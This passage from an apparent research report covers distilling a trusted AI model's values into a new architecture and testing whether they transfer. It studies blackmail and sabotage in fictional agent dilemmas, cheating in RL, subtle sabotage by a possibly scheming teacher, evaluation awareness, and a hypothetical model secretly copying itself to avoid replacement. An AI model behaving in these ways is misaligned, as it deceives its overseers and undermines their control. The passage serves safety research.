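If the developer distils last, no later capability training can weaken the dispositions. Thinking Machines Lab used this order to repair instruction following. The main drawback is that the student may by then know more than its teacher. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how reasoning training weakens safety and restoring safety weakens reasoning. A developer can limit the loss of capability by having the teacher supervise the student only on prompts that involve values.

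Late distillation may also hide a bad habit without removing it. If RL has taught the student to cheat on programming tasks, training it to match an honest teacher could leave it, like the bilingual model, able to resume the habit after a little more training.

Distilling before capability training could prevent some habits from forming. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that values an agent learned early persisted and that prominent features inhibited the formation of new values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on beneficial traits and then on bad health advice. Its scores on three broad measures of alignment fell by 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.27 to 0.46 for a model without the first stage. The comparison model had received no RL, so the benefit might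 come from extra RL of any kind. Khursheed and colleagues showed that when later training rewards breaking a rule, early training does not protect the rule for long.

Plaut trained models on helpfulness first, on safety first, and on both together. All the results lay close to one line on which more helpfulness meant less safety, so changing the order did not remove the conflict. A converted student needs early distillation anyway to repair its new layers, so the safest plan is probably to include prompts about values at that stage and distil on them again, more briefly, after capability training.

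### Repeating distillation at intervals

A developer can also interrupt capability training to repair dispositions before they drift far, and the repairs can be short. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* restored the safety of searches within 200 training steps and preserved performance on harmless questions.

But each repair can make the student forget some of what it has just learned, especially if the teacher differs from it in ways unrelated to values. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. Suppose a student answers safely in style A 40% of the time, safely in style B 40% of the time and unsafely 20% of the time. A repair that raises each safe style to 45% moves the student by a KL divergence of 0.044. If the teacher strongly prefers style A, and the repair produces 85% A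 and 5% B, the student is just as safe but has moved by 0.669. If forgetting grows with KL divergence, as the paper assumes, the larger movement makes the student forget more without making it safer. An old assistant may well differ from its successor in style, so it makes sense to keep repairs short and restrict them to prompts where the student's conduct has changed.

### Mixing the teacher's data into later training

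Another way to preserve dispositions is to keep the teacher's replies in the training data throughout. In a small simulation, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) taught learners a rule of conduct and then rewarded them only for completing tasks. A network that learned only from its newest experience went from almost never breaking the rule to breaking it 99.9% of the time. A network that also kept training on all its earlier experience broke it at most 0.01% of the time. But retaining earlier experience also preserved bad habits. When such a network started with 2,000 rounds of task-only training, it still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of learning it.

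Partial mixing has weaker effects in language models. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's Alpaca training, the model gave harmful answers 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% of the time. These rates are lower than the 31.8% without safety examples but far above the original 5.5%, and adding more examples did not consistently help. Khursheed and colleagues mixed in rewards for following the model's rules during RL, but harmful answers to the disguised requests still reached 65%, and cheating on programming tasks did not fall.

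A mixture with 10% old data needs about 11% more training to cover the same amount of new material. The student should generate at least some of the replies itself, and the teacher should score those.

### A KL penalty towards the distilled model

The developer can discourage drift during capability training by freezing a copy of the distilled student and subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to $\beta$ times the student's KL divergence from that copy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that *RL's Razor* found a very strong relationship between this divergence and forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), so the developer can also use the divergence as a warning sign that takes little compute. Plaut's 84% persistence figure came from training that penalised distance from the model produced by the previous stage.

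The penalty requires memory for the frozen copy and an extra pass through it for every reply. A strong penalty also limits how much the student can learn, while a weak one may protect very little. Cho and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 for their models with 7 billion parameters. At that setting, the best model under their objective would give almost only successful answers. For a problem that the starting model solves half the time, their worst-case bound would then allow safety to change by as much as its full range. Their assistants probably stayed fairly safe more because the rewards had little to do with safety than because of the penalty.

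A divergence penalty measured only on mathematics problems does not directly constrain how the model replies to harmful requests. The developer can therefore add prompts about values to each batch and apply the penalty to those as well, without a reward. This in effect continues the distillation during capability training, with a frozen copy of the student as the teacher.

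## Distilling from the aligned model or repeating its alignment training

A developer can also give a new model its predecessor's values by repeating the old model's alignment training, if it still has the data, written principles and reward models (models that score replies during reinforcement learning) used in that training. This teaches the new model what the developer intended, whereas distillation teaches it to behave as the old model actually does. The results differ wherever the original training failed or had a useful side effect that nobody planned.

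| | Distilling from the old assistant | Repeating its alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A teacher the developer trusts, and prompts that bring out its dispositions | Training data, reward models and written principles |
| Main costs | Running the teacher, and sometimes a loss of ability | Reinforcement learning, and staff time to adapt the recipe |
| May pass on by accident | The teacher's faults and vulnerabilities | Traits of the models that wrote the data or scored the replies |
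| Effect of a new architecture | Harder if the models share no weights or split text differently | The data still fit, but the new model may learn something different from them |

Distillation usually takes less compute than repeating the original training. Redwood Research expects that distilling what a model learned in reinforcement learning back into its base model will mostly continue to take far less compute than the reinforcement learning itself. It is less sure about pretraining, and does not know whether distillation could reproduce a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the compute. But a developer has to train the new model's abilities anyway, so distillation should be compared only with the alignment training, which can take little compute.

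Redwood also considers models that reason in internal vectors ("neuralese") instead of words. Distilling such a model from its text might be much less efficient, because the student would have to learn more hidden computation. The hybrids described so far still write their reasoning in words, so this concern applies to later architectures.

### Alignment training on a hybrid

*Nemotron 3 Super* describes alignment training on a hybrid model. NVIDIA followed the general post-training recipe it had used for Nemotron 3 Nano. Both models are Mamba hybrids, so NVIDIA did not apply the recipe to a different architecture.

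The supervised stage used more than 7 million examples, or 80 billion tokens. For its safety examples, NVIDIA took prompts from four existing collections and added new ones to expose needless refusals, demographic bias and copying of copyrighted text. It then used labels and small classifiers to assign each prompt a type of response, such as offering helpline information, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering the harmless part of a request and ignoring malicious instructions hidden in it. NVIDIA generated brief reasoning about why the prompt might be unsafe, then a reply based on that reasoning. It removed any reply that a content filter flagged.

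Reinforcement learning came next, in three stages. In the first, the model trained in 21 environments at once, because training in one at a time had severely reduced performance elsewhere. Two of the environments were for safety, one to discourage needless refusals and the other to strengthen resistance to jailbreaks. To find difficult jailbreaks, NVIDIA attacked an early checkpoint that had completed only supervised training and kept the prompts that worked. Searching for jailbreaks on the new model also suits a change of architecture, because the new architecture may have different weaknesses.

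The second stage covered software engineering. In the third, a reward model scored replies according to written principles, which let NVIDIA guide the hybrid's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity. NVIDIA built this reward model from a Qwen3 transformer, but it could score the hybrid's replies because it needed only their text as input.

None of these materials depends on the student's internal design, which is a major advantage of repeating the alignment training. However, much of the supervised data came from other developers' models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. NVIDIA used these models for their skill at mathematics, programming and tool use, but Tang and Yen found that even correct answers can carry a teacher's preferences. A developer who repeats such a recipe is therefore also distilling from teachers whose values perhaps nobody has examined.

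The same post-training may work about equally well on both architectures. In the Priming experiments, a Qwen3 transformer and the hybrid converted from it scored almost the same after this training. The tests measured abilities, so they don't show whether the two models also acquired the same dispositions.

### Reusing reasons and principles

Repeating a model's alignment training on a new base model also repeats any gaps in that training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that the main cause was safety training made up almost entirely of chat, which didn't teach the models how to behave when acting on their own with tools, so they fell back on habits from pretraining. A new base model given the same training would have the same gap, and if its pretraining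 differed, it could fall back on different habits.

The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took a misaligned action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
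| The same kind of dilemma, with replies that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Showing the model the right action helped only a little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding good reasons helped much more. The advice data were the most efficient, even though the user faces the dilemma in them and the assistant only advises. They also produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

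Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the prompts and replies for the advice data, then rewrote each reply using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a written account of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of about 1%. An old assistant's unedited replies can therefore be much worse teaching material than the same replies corrected against written principles.

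Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A model trained on a large set of these and then given ordinary chat training blackmailed in 19% of runs, compared with 65% without them. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as conversations. A developer could add such documents to the training of any new base model. To convert a finished assistant instead, they would have to add the documents after its chat training, and that order is untested.

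The benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that training was meant to make the model less harmful, so the result doesn't show that the benefit would survive training that rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in that kind of training. They worked mainly with two sizes of Claude and warn that other developers' base models may respond differently.

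In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it gave the AI another name. A developer who renames the successor should therefore test it under both the old and new names, and change the name in any documents they reuse.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This weakens the case for repeating the training, because a recipe that worked on the old model may not give the new one the same behaviour outside the training examples. It also limits distillation, because if the old assistant behaves well only in certain contexts, even a perfect copy will do the same.

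Adapting a recipe takes many rounds of experiments, but AI can now do some of that work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models by itself. For each of 10 kinds of alignment failure, it found a fix that improved the target benchmarks without reducing capabilities. This should make it easier to repeat alignment training on a new architecture. However, the search optimises benchmark scores, and a model can do well on the targeted test and still misbehave elsewhere, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

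### Safety data from the student or from another teacher

A developer can also have the new model, or student, write its own safety data. *ThinkSafe* does this with a frozen copy of the student. It adds an instruction before each harmful prompt to treat the prompt as harmful and refuse. The copy writes its reasoning and a reply, a separate safety model removes unsafe replies, and the student trains on the rest without the added instruction. The copy answers harmless prompts normally.

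The method's main theoretical argument concerns how far safety training has to move a model. Let $p$ be the student's distribution of replies to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those replies that the filter accepts, and $p^+$ the student's distribution over accepted replies only. If the developer trains the student towards any distribution $r$ of accepted replies, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

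The first term is the unavoidable cost of giving only safe replies. If the filter accepts a quarter of the student's replies, it is 1.39. The second term is zero only if the target is the student's own mixture of safe replies. Another teacher usually adds to it by reasoning or writing differently. (The instruction to refuse also adds something, because it changes which safe replies the student tends to write.)

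Experiments on transformers compared this approach with using data from larger teachers. In the table, the safety score averages the rates of harmful replies on three benchmarks and the rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better. The reasoning score is average accuracy on four tests.

| Student | Source of safety data | Safety score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.6% | 76.1% |
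| Qwen3-8B | The student itself | 4.5% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000 selected replies from a larger teacher | 15.4% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | None | 39.1% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | The student itself | 19.1% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 33.7% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 1,000 selected replies from a larger teacher | 13.6% | 64.5% |

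Training on DeepSeek-R1's replies made Qwen3-8B less safe, even though the replies had been collected as safety data. Training on the selected replies made the other student safer than training on its own data did, but lowered its reasoning score by about three points. These methods differ in more than the teacher, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated data.

In a more direct comparison, two small models from different families trained on each other's data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B improved its safety score by 14.3 points when it trained on data from Qwen3-1.7B, but by only 8.0 points when it trained on its own. Data from another family's model can therefore improve a student's safety more than the student's own data. However, both students lost reasoning ability in the exchange, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 points.

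For a developer who wants to preserve values, the second term in the equation is partly desirable. Suppose the old assistant asks an apparently distressed user whether they are safe before it declines a request, while the new model just declines. A filter would accept both replies. Self-generated data would preserve the new model's way of declining, whereas distillation would move the student towards the old assistant's, which is what the developer wants. ThinkSafe can make a model safe by the filter's standard without making it resemble its predecessor.

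The method also depends on the student's existing ability to recognize what is harmful, which a base model may lack. A student converted from a finished assistant is a better candidate, provided it can still write coherent replies. The method would then be a quick repair. On Qwen3-0.6B, generating the data and training took about three hours, compared with 37 hours of training for an on-policy version with a similar safety score.

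### Combining the routes

A developer with both a trusted teacher and its original alignment training recipe can use each where it works best. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues converted their assistants, distilled them on the teacher's replies and then gave them preference training. This order makes sense because a converted student must relearn how to hold a conversation before it can learn much from comparisons between replies. Their chat tests do not show which dispositions came from the teacher and which from the preference training.

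Tang and Yen found that later preference training doesn't necessarily erase a teacher's influence. This helps a developer who distills from a good teacher and then repeats the original alignment training, but that training may not correct a teacher's mistakes.

Alternatively, the developer can repeat the alignment training first and use the old model as a teacher only where the result is weak. Some parts of good conduct are easy to write down, such as which weapons questions to refuse. Others, such as how to be frank with a grieving user without being cruel, may exist only in the old model's behaviour. The developer could compare the two models on a wide range of prompts, have people judge the replies that differ, and distil only on the kinds of prompt where the old model does better. Where the old model is weak, the developer can rewrite its replies to follow the principles, as Kutasov and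 colleagues did.

Neither route clearly produces more durable alignment. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, safety learned through distillation lasted longer than safety learned through ordinary post-training when the teacher had learned safety in pretraining, but not when the teacher had learned it in post-training.

### When the old model may be misaligned

So far the developer has trusted the old assistant. Redwood Research instead considers a powerful model that may be seriously misaligned, where the developer wants to keep the model's abilities but not its aims. Redwood Research suggests training a weaker model, or one with random weights, to imitate selected examples of the powerful model's work. The student could be the original base model, if the developer is confident that it has no dangerous aims.

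This approach might work because the developer can choose what the student imitates. Suppose a model could become capable only by training in programming environments where it often cheated, and the cheating gave it a general tendency to deceive. Filtering the cheating out of the original training might have removed too much useful experience, and reinforcement learning would have rewarded any cheating the filter missed. Once the model is capable, it can produce work on any set of tasks. The developer can train it to behave honestly on one set, filter out any remaining cheating, and train the student only on the work that is left.

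Redwood deliberately leaves out methods, such as conversion, that match a teacher's internal activity or start the student from the teacher's weights, because using them would lose many of the safety benefits. Most of the choices that help preserve a trusted teacher's values are therefore wrong for one whose values are in doubt.

| Choice | To keep the teacher's dispositions | To leave them behind |
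|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The teacher's own | An earlier base model, or random weights |
| Internal activity | Match it where this helps | Do not match it |
| Prompts | Include many that bring out values | Include only what the needed abilities require |
| Teacher's replies | Keep them as written | Filter them, or have a trusted model replace them |

Trying to leave the bad dispositions behind could still fail. The teacher might sabotage some of its work too subtly for anyone to notice. The student might reconstruct the teacher's internal structure even from harmless work. Or, if training capable models tends to produce schemers, which hide their real aims while appearing to cooperate, the student could become one whatever examples it imitates. Repeating the alignment training would not avoid this last problem either.

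To catch subtle sabotage, Redwood proposes questioning the student about training examples during distillation. At first the student is honest but too weak to understand what is wrong with an example, and by the end it may understand but have learned to lie. In between, it may understand the problem and still report it honestly. The developer can lengthen this period by leaving the most suspicious examples until last. The method works only if the bad examples are the sole source of serious misalignment.

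Filtering is also unreliable, since it failed to stop distress and blackmail from passing to students through ordinary replies. The same weak cues that might carry a trusted model's care for its users could carry an untrusted model's willingness to deceive them. More reliable transfer would therefore make distillation more useful with a trusted teacher but dangerous with an untrusted one. In experiments so far, transfer has been partial and has varied by trait, so developers cannot yet rely on distillation to either keep a disposition or remove it.

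### Choosing between them

The main advantage of distilling from a trusted model is its record. Suppose a recipe gives a model a serious hidden fault 10% of the time, and testing and a year of use would reveal four out of five such faults. After a clean year, the chance that the old model has one is

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.20}{0.10\times 0.20+0.90}\approx 2\%.$$

A new run of the recipe would again have a 10% chance of producing a fault. If distillation always passed on the old model's fault and introduced a new one 5% of the time, the student would have a fault about 7% of the time, which is better than repetition. If it introduced a new one 10% of the time, the student would have a fault about 12% of the time, which is worse. These numbers are invented, but they show that the old model's record is useful only if the copy is accurate, and accuracy is least certain when the architecture changes.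 The record also supports repetition to some extent, because if faults come from the recipe's data and not from chance in each run, a clean year suggests that the recipe is sound too.

Distillation is therefore most attractive when the old assistant has a long record of good behaviour, the developer can convert it and keep its tokenizer, and part of the original recipe is lost or hard to reproduce. Repeating the alignment training is better when the recipe is complete and its principles are written down, when the new model comes from a separate pretraining run, or when the old assistant has known faults. It also becomes more attractive as the new model's abilities grow, because the new model will face decisions for which the old one has no good judgement to copy.

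If the developer seriously doubts the old model, the new model should not start from the old one's weights or learn about values from its replies. Repeating the old alignment training unchanged would also be a mistake until the developer knows whether that training caused the problem.

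## Testing whether a disposition has arrived

A student can match its teacher on the developer's main benchmark and still act differently in the situations that matter most. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticises the assumption that a student that matches its teacher on one score will match it on others, and argues that developers should specify what the student must preserve and then measure it. For values, this means listing the dispositions and writing a test for each before training begins.

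### Preparing the tests

Each entry on the list should describe a kind of situation, the conduct the developer expects there, and the largest acceptable difference from the teacher. "If a user has said she is twelve, the assistant will not help her meet someone she knows only online" is specific enough to test, while "careful with children" is too vague. A developer who writes the list after training may choose the dispositions that happened to transfer.

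The developer then runs every test on the teacher, and the teacher's rate on each test is the target for the student. If the teacher gives a warning in 70% of conversations, a student that gives one in 95% differs from the teacher, even if the difference looks like an improvement. If the teacher hardly shows a disposition on its test, the test cannot measure transfer and needs rewriting.

The test situations have to stay out of the training prompts. Reserving whole kinds of situation for testing is safer than only deleting identical sentences, because the student could learn the right answer from a reworded version. For example, a developer could train on dangerous requests about chemicals and test on dangerous requests about electricity. Anthropic's tool Bloom writes test scenarios from a description of a behaviour and optional example transcripts, so a developer can produce new ones after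 training has finished. A few tests should still resemble the training prompts, to show whether a student that fails the reserved situations never learned the disposition or learned it without generalising it.

### Testing conduct

Perplexity and multiple-choice scores can hide serious damage from a change of architecture. In *When Perplexity Lies*, Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, one of the converted students that did badly in Raje and colleagues' mathematics tests. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, it averaged 0.2 points behind its teacher when scored by the probability it gave each option, but 20.8 points behind when both models had to write their answers. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the student scored 46.6 and the teacher 71.4. In the researchers' own conversions, scoring by probability sometimes reversed the ranking of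 two designs, so a developer who relied on it could pick the worse student.

Asking the student what it would do is also a weak test. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of a model that learns it will be replaced and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. The question includes every relevant fact and offers two answers. An agent at work would find the news in one email among chats, documents and files, and would have to realise by itself that copying was possible. They concede that the evidence on how far a model's answers differ from its actions as an agent is preliminary. Still, if the student will use tools after release, the developer should judge its actions with tools in a simulated workplace.

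### Choosing the comparisons

To show that the teacher's disposition caused a change in the student's conduct, the developer needs a control student with the same starting weights, prompts and training settings, taught by a model that lacks the trait. Comparing the student only with its untrained version shows whether training changed its conduct, but not whether the disposition was the cause, since training on almost any answers can make a model more or less cautious.

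In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a system prompt gives the teacher a trait, and the control student trains on text from the same model without that prompt. A developer cannot remove a real assistant's values by deleting a prompt. The closest substitute is to train the control student on text from a checkpoint saved before the assistant's alignment training, because a different assistant would also differ in style and knowledge.

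Suppose the teacher protects a stranger's private details in 90% of test conversations. The untrained student does so in 40%, the control student in 60% and the distilled student in 75%. Training on the control teacher's answers accounts for a rise of 20 points, and the trusted teacher's answers for another 15. The distilled student has covered half the distance from the control to the teacher:

$$\frac{75-60}{90-60}=0.5.$$

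A converted student may also have received the disposition through copied weights. The control student would then show it too, and the developer would learn that the teacher's answers added little. The developer could still accept the converted student, because acceptance depends on how closely it matches the teacher.

### Intervals and training seeds

The July blackmail experiment, in which a transformer taught a hybrid, supplies counts for a worked example. Nemotron blackmailed the executive in 7 of 150 runs before training and 116 of 450 afterwards. The most common 95% interval for a rate is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it is unreliable for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, it contained the true rate only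 92.5% of the time. If the behaviour never occurs, its width is zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

This gives about 2% to 9% before training and 22% to 30% afterwards. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval is one of the two best for small tests with yes-or-no results.

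The untrained Nemotron blackmailed nobody in 150 runs of a version of the scenario without a conflict of goals. A model with a true blackmail rate of 2% would produce 150 runs without blackmail about 5% of the time ($0.98^{150}\approx 0.05$), so the result excludes only rates above about 2%. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without blackmail.

The 450 runs after training came from three students with different random seeds, whose rates ranged from 21% to 31%. The interval of 22% to 30% doesn't account for this spread. If each student counts as one observation, the interval for the recipe's average rate widens to roughly 13% to 38%. It is this wide mainly because there are only three students, but it still lies above the range for the untrained model.

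Seeds can matter more than the differences a developer wants to measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. From the standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, they estimated how many seeds each recipe needs to reveal a true difference $\Delta$ nine times in ten:

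$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40. But all three models reasoned in Greek, so a behaviour can vary much less than a test score. The developer therefore has to measure the spread separately for each disposition.

Few developers can train a large student 11 times, but they can repeat the recipe on a smaller student with different seeds to find out whether it works reliably. They can then test the student they plan to release as thoroughly as their resources allow, because success with other seeds does not guarantee that this student is sound.

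Many replies to one scenario also give less information than the same number of replies to different scenarios. If replies to the same scenario have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ of them give as much information as $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent replies. With 50 scenarios, 20 replies to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 replies are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. All 450 blackmail runs used one scenario, so even the wider interval applies only to that scenario.

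### Inability that looks like good conduct

A student can get a perfect safety score because it is incapable of the misconduct. The July researcher also tried the blackmail scenario on students built from Llama 3.2 3B. In one attempt, without a working email tool, the model wrote up to 80 emails in the names of all the characters but sent none as the assistant. Another attempt used a simple text format for a single email, and 28 of the distilled student's 60 replies degenerated into gibberish or stray formatting. Only one of its 30 runs with the goal conflict proposed blackmail. The researcher attributed the low rate mostly to the model's inability to handle the scenario.

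Google DeepMind found a less obvious case. Its fine-tuned Olmo model almost never blackmailed, but its reasoning also almost never mentioned that blackmail was possible. Assuming that a model has to notice the opportunity first,

$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices})\times P(\text{blackmail}\mid\text{notices}).$$

Two students can have the same 1% blackmail rate for different reasons. One might notice the opportunity for blackmail in only 2% of runs and take it half the time, while the other notices it in every run and takes it 1% of the time. If later training teaches the first student to notice the opportunity in 80% of runs, its blackmail rate could rise to 40%. The developer should therefore report both the overall rate and the rate among runs in which the student noticed the opportunity. The first student would notice it only about three times in 150 runs, so estimating the second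 rate would take many more runs or a scenario with a more obvious opportunity.

To check for inability, the developer can first give the student a harmless task with the same steps, such as finding two clashing appointments in the inbox and emailing the right person. If the student fails this task, its score on the blackmail test can't count as a pass. The developer can then tell the student to carry out the misconduct in the simulation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability roughly as what a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a direct instruction is one way to make it try. If the student tries and fails, its clean record is not evidence about its disposition. If it refuses, the developer has to rely on the harmless task as evidence of ability. The developer can also ask the student what options it sees, but should do so in separate runs because asking during the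 main test might suggest blackmail to it.

Refusal tests need a similar check, especially for converted students that drift into repetition. Suppose a student gives 5 harmful answers, 55 refusals and 40 unintelligible replies to 100 harmful requests. Its attack success rate is 5% overall but 8% among intelligible replies, and further training may make the other 40 intelligible. The developer should report unintelligible replies separately and repeat the test whenever the student's abilities improve.

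### Prompt format and awareness of testing

A disposition may appear in one prompt format but not in another. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the code data. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

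The experiments involved fine-tuning within one model family, but they suggest testing a distilled student with and without the expected system prompt, in plain text and in the chat format, and with prompts that resemble each part of the training data in form or subject. The teacher should take the same tests, because a student can copy a teacher's weakness in one format.

The student may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Results for harmless requests, used as a control, hardly changed between conditions. Because both statements reduced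 compliance with harmful requests, a difference between two versions of a prompt does not by itself prove that a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested.

A developer can give the teacher and student matched versions of each test, such as one that mentions a grader and one that doesn't, and compare how much each model's behavior changes. If mentioning a grader lowers the teacher's harmful compliance from 6% to 4% and the student's from 20% to 4%, a developer who ran only the version with the grader would see no difference between the two models.

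The developer should also search the student's reasoning for remarks about tests or simulations. Distillation could teach this suspicion, because for 2,327 of the 10,000 Olmo prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. But a lack of such remarks is only weak evidence that the student doesn't suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost none from most open models in scenarios like the blackmail test, and studied unspoken awareness through the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on how awareness affects behaviour mixed. It cites a study in which training models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer, although they never mentioned being tested.

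### Measuring several traits at once

Training on one trait can raise others, so a higher score on one test may reflect a general shift rather than the transfer of that trait. A confusion matrix can help distinguish these. The developer makes several versions of the teacher, each with a different trait, and drops any trait that the teacher does not show on its test. The developer then trains a separate student on each remaining version and gives every student every test. The numbers below are invented and show rises over the untrained student, in percentage points.

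| Teacher's trait | Caution test | Honesty test | Privacy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 20 | 9 | 7 |
| Honesty | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Privacy | 13 | 8 | 12 |

The student of the privacy teacher gained more in caution than in privacy. But every student became more cautious, and this one gained more in privacy than the other two did. A linear model describes the rise for teacher $i$ on test $j$ as

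$$y_{ij}=\mu+r_i+c_j+\gamma d_{ij}+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general level, $r_i$ is the overall effect of teacher $i$, and $c_j$ is the tendency of test $j$ to rise whichever teacher is used. $d_{ij}$ is 1 when the test matches the teacher's trait and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures specific transfer. In a complete table, the estimate of $\gamma$ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. Here that is $15-9=6$ points, so most of the average rise on the matching tests was not specific to the teacher's trait. Repeating the experiment with different seeds gives an interval for $\gamma$. With many traits, the developer can run fewer evaluations by keeping the diagonal and only some of the other cells, as long as every row and column still has enough cells for comparison.

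*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* shows why testing a student only for its teacher's own trait can mislead. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. The teacher and student always had the same base model. Comparing against other traits may matter even more across architectures, where damage from conversion can shift many test results together.

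### Rebuilding probes

A developer may already have probes for the old assistant. A probe is a direction $w$ in a model's internal activity $h$, and the dot product $w^\top h$ gives a score for some concept, such as whether a statement is true. The same direction can mean something else in another model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore fitted a linear map $M$ from one model's activity to another's on neutral text. To use a teacher's probe $w_T$ on a student's activity $h_S$, the developer would compute

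$$w_T^\top M h_S=(M^\top w_T)^\top h_S,$$

so the translated probe is $M^\top w_T$. For truthfulness and sentiment, translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The models were Llama, Gemma and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, so some pairs differed in architecture, but none was a converted student and its teacher.

A probe fitted on the teacher will run without an error on a converted student with the same number of dimensions, even if its scores no longer mean anything. It is safer to fit a new probe on labelled examples of the student's activations and check it on held-out examples.

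Where the probe is placed also matters. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that probes on the raw final state of a small Mamba model always predicted the most common class. A better place to start is the residual stream, the running signal that passes from layer to layer in both architectures. Even there, *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found that Mamba models spread their activity over more dimensions than comparable transformers. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) found that three quarters of the way through the network, Mamba matched transformers about as well as transformers matched each other, but it matched them much less well at the last layer.

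Even a working probe does not show how the student will act. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

### Acceptance checklist

| Check | What a pass can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers and actions match the teacher's in reserved situations | The student acts like the teacher there | Its conduct in situations nobody tested |
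| The student is closer to the teacher than the control student is | The teacher's answers contributed to the match | How much copied weights contributed |
| The whole interval lies within the agreed limit | Failures are probably rare enough on these tests | That failures never happen |
| Results hold over several seeds | The recipe works repeatedly | That an untested student is sound |
| The student can do the task and notices the opportunity | Good conduct is not just inability | That it will last as abilities grow |
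| Conduct holds across formats and introductions | It does not depend on the cues tested | That no other cue changes it |
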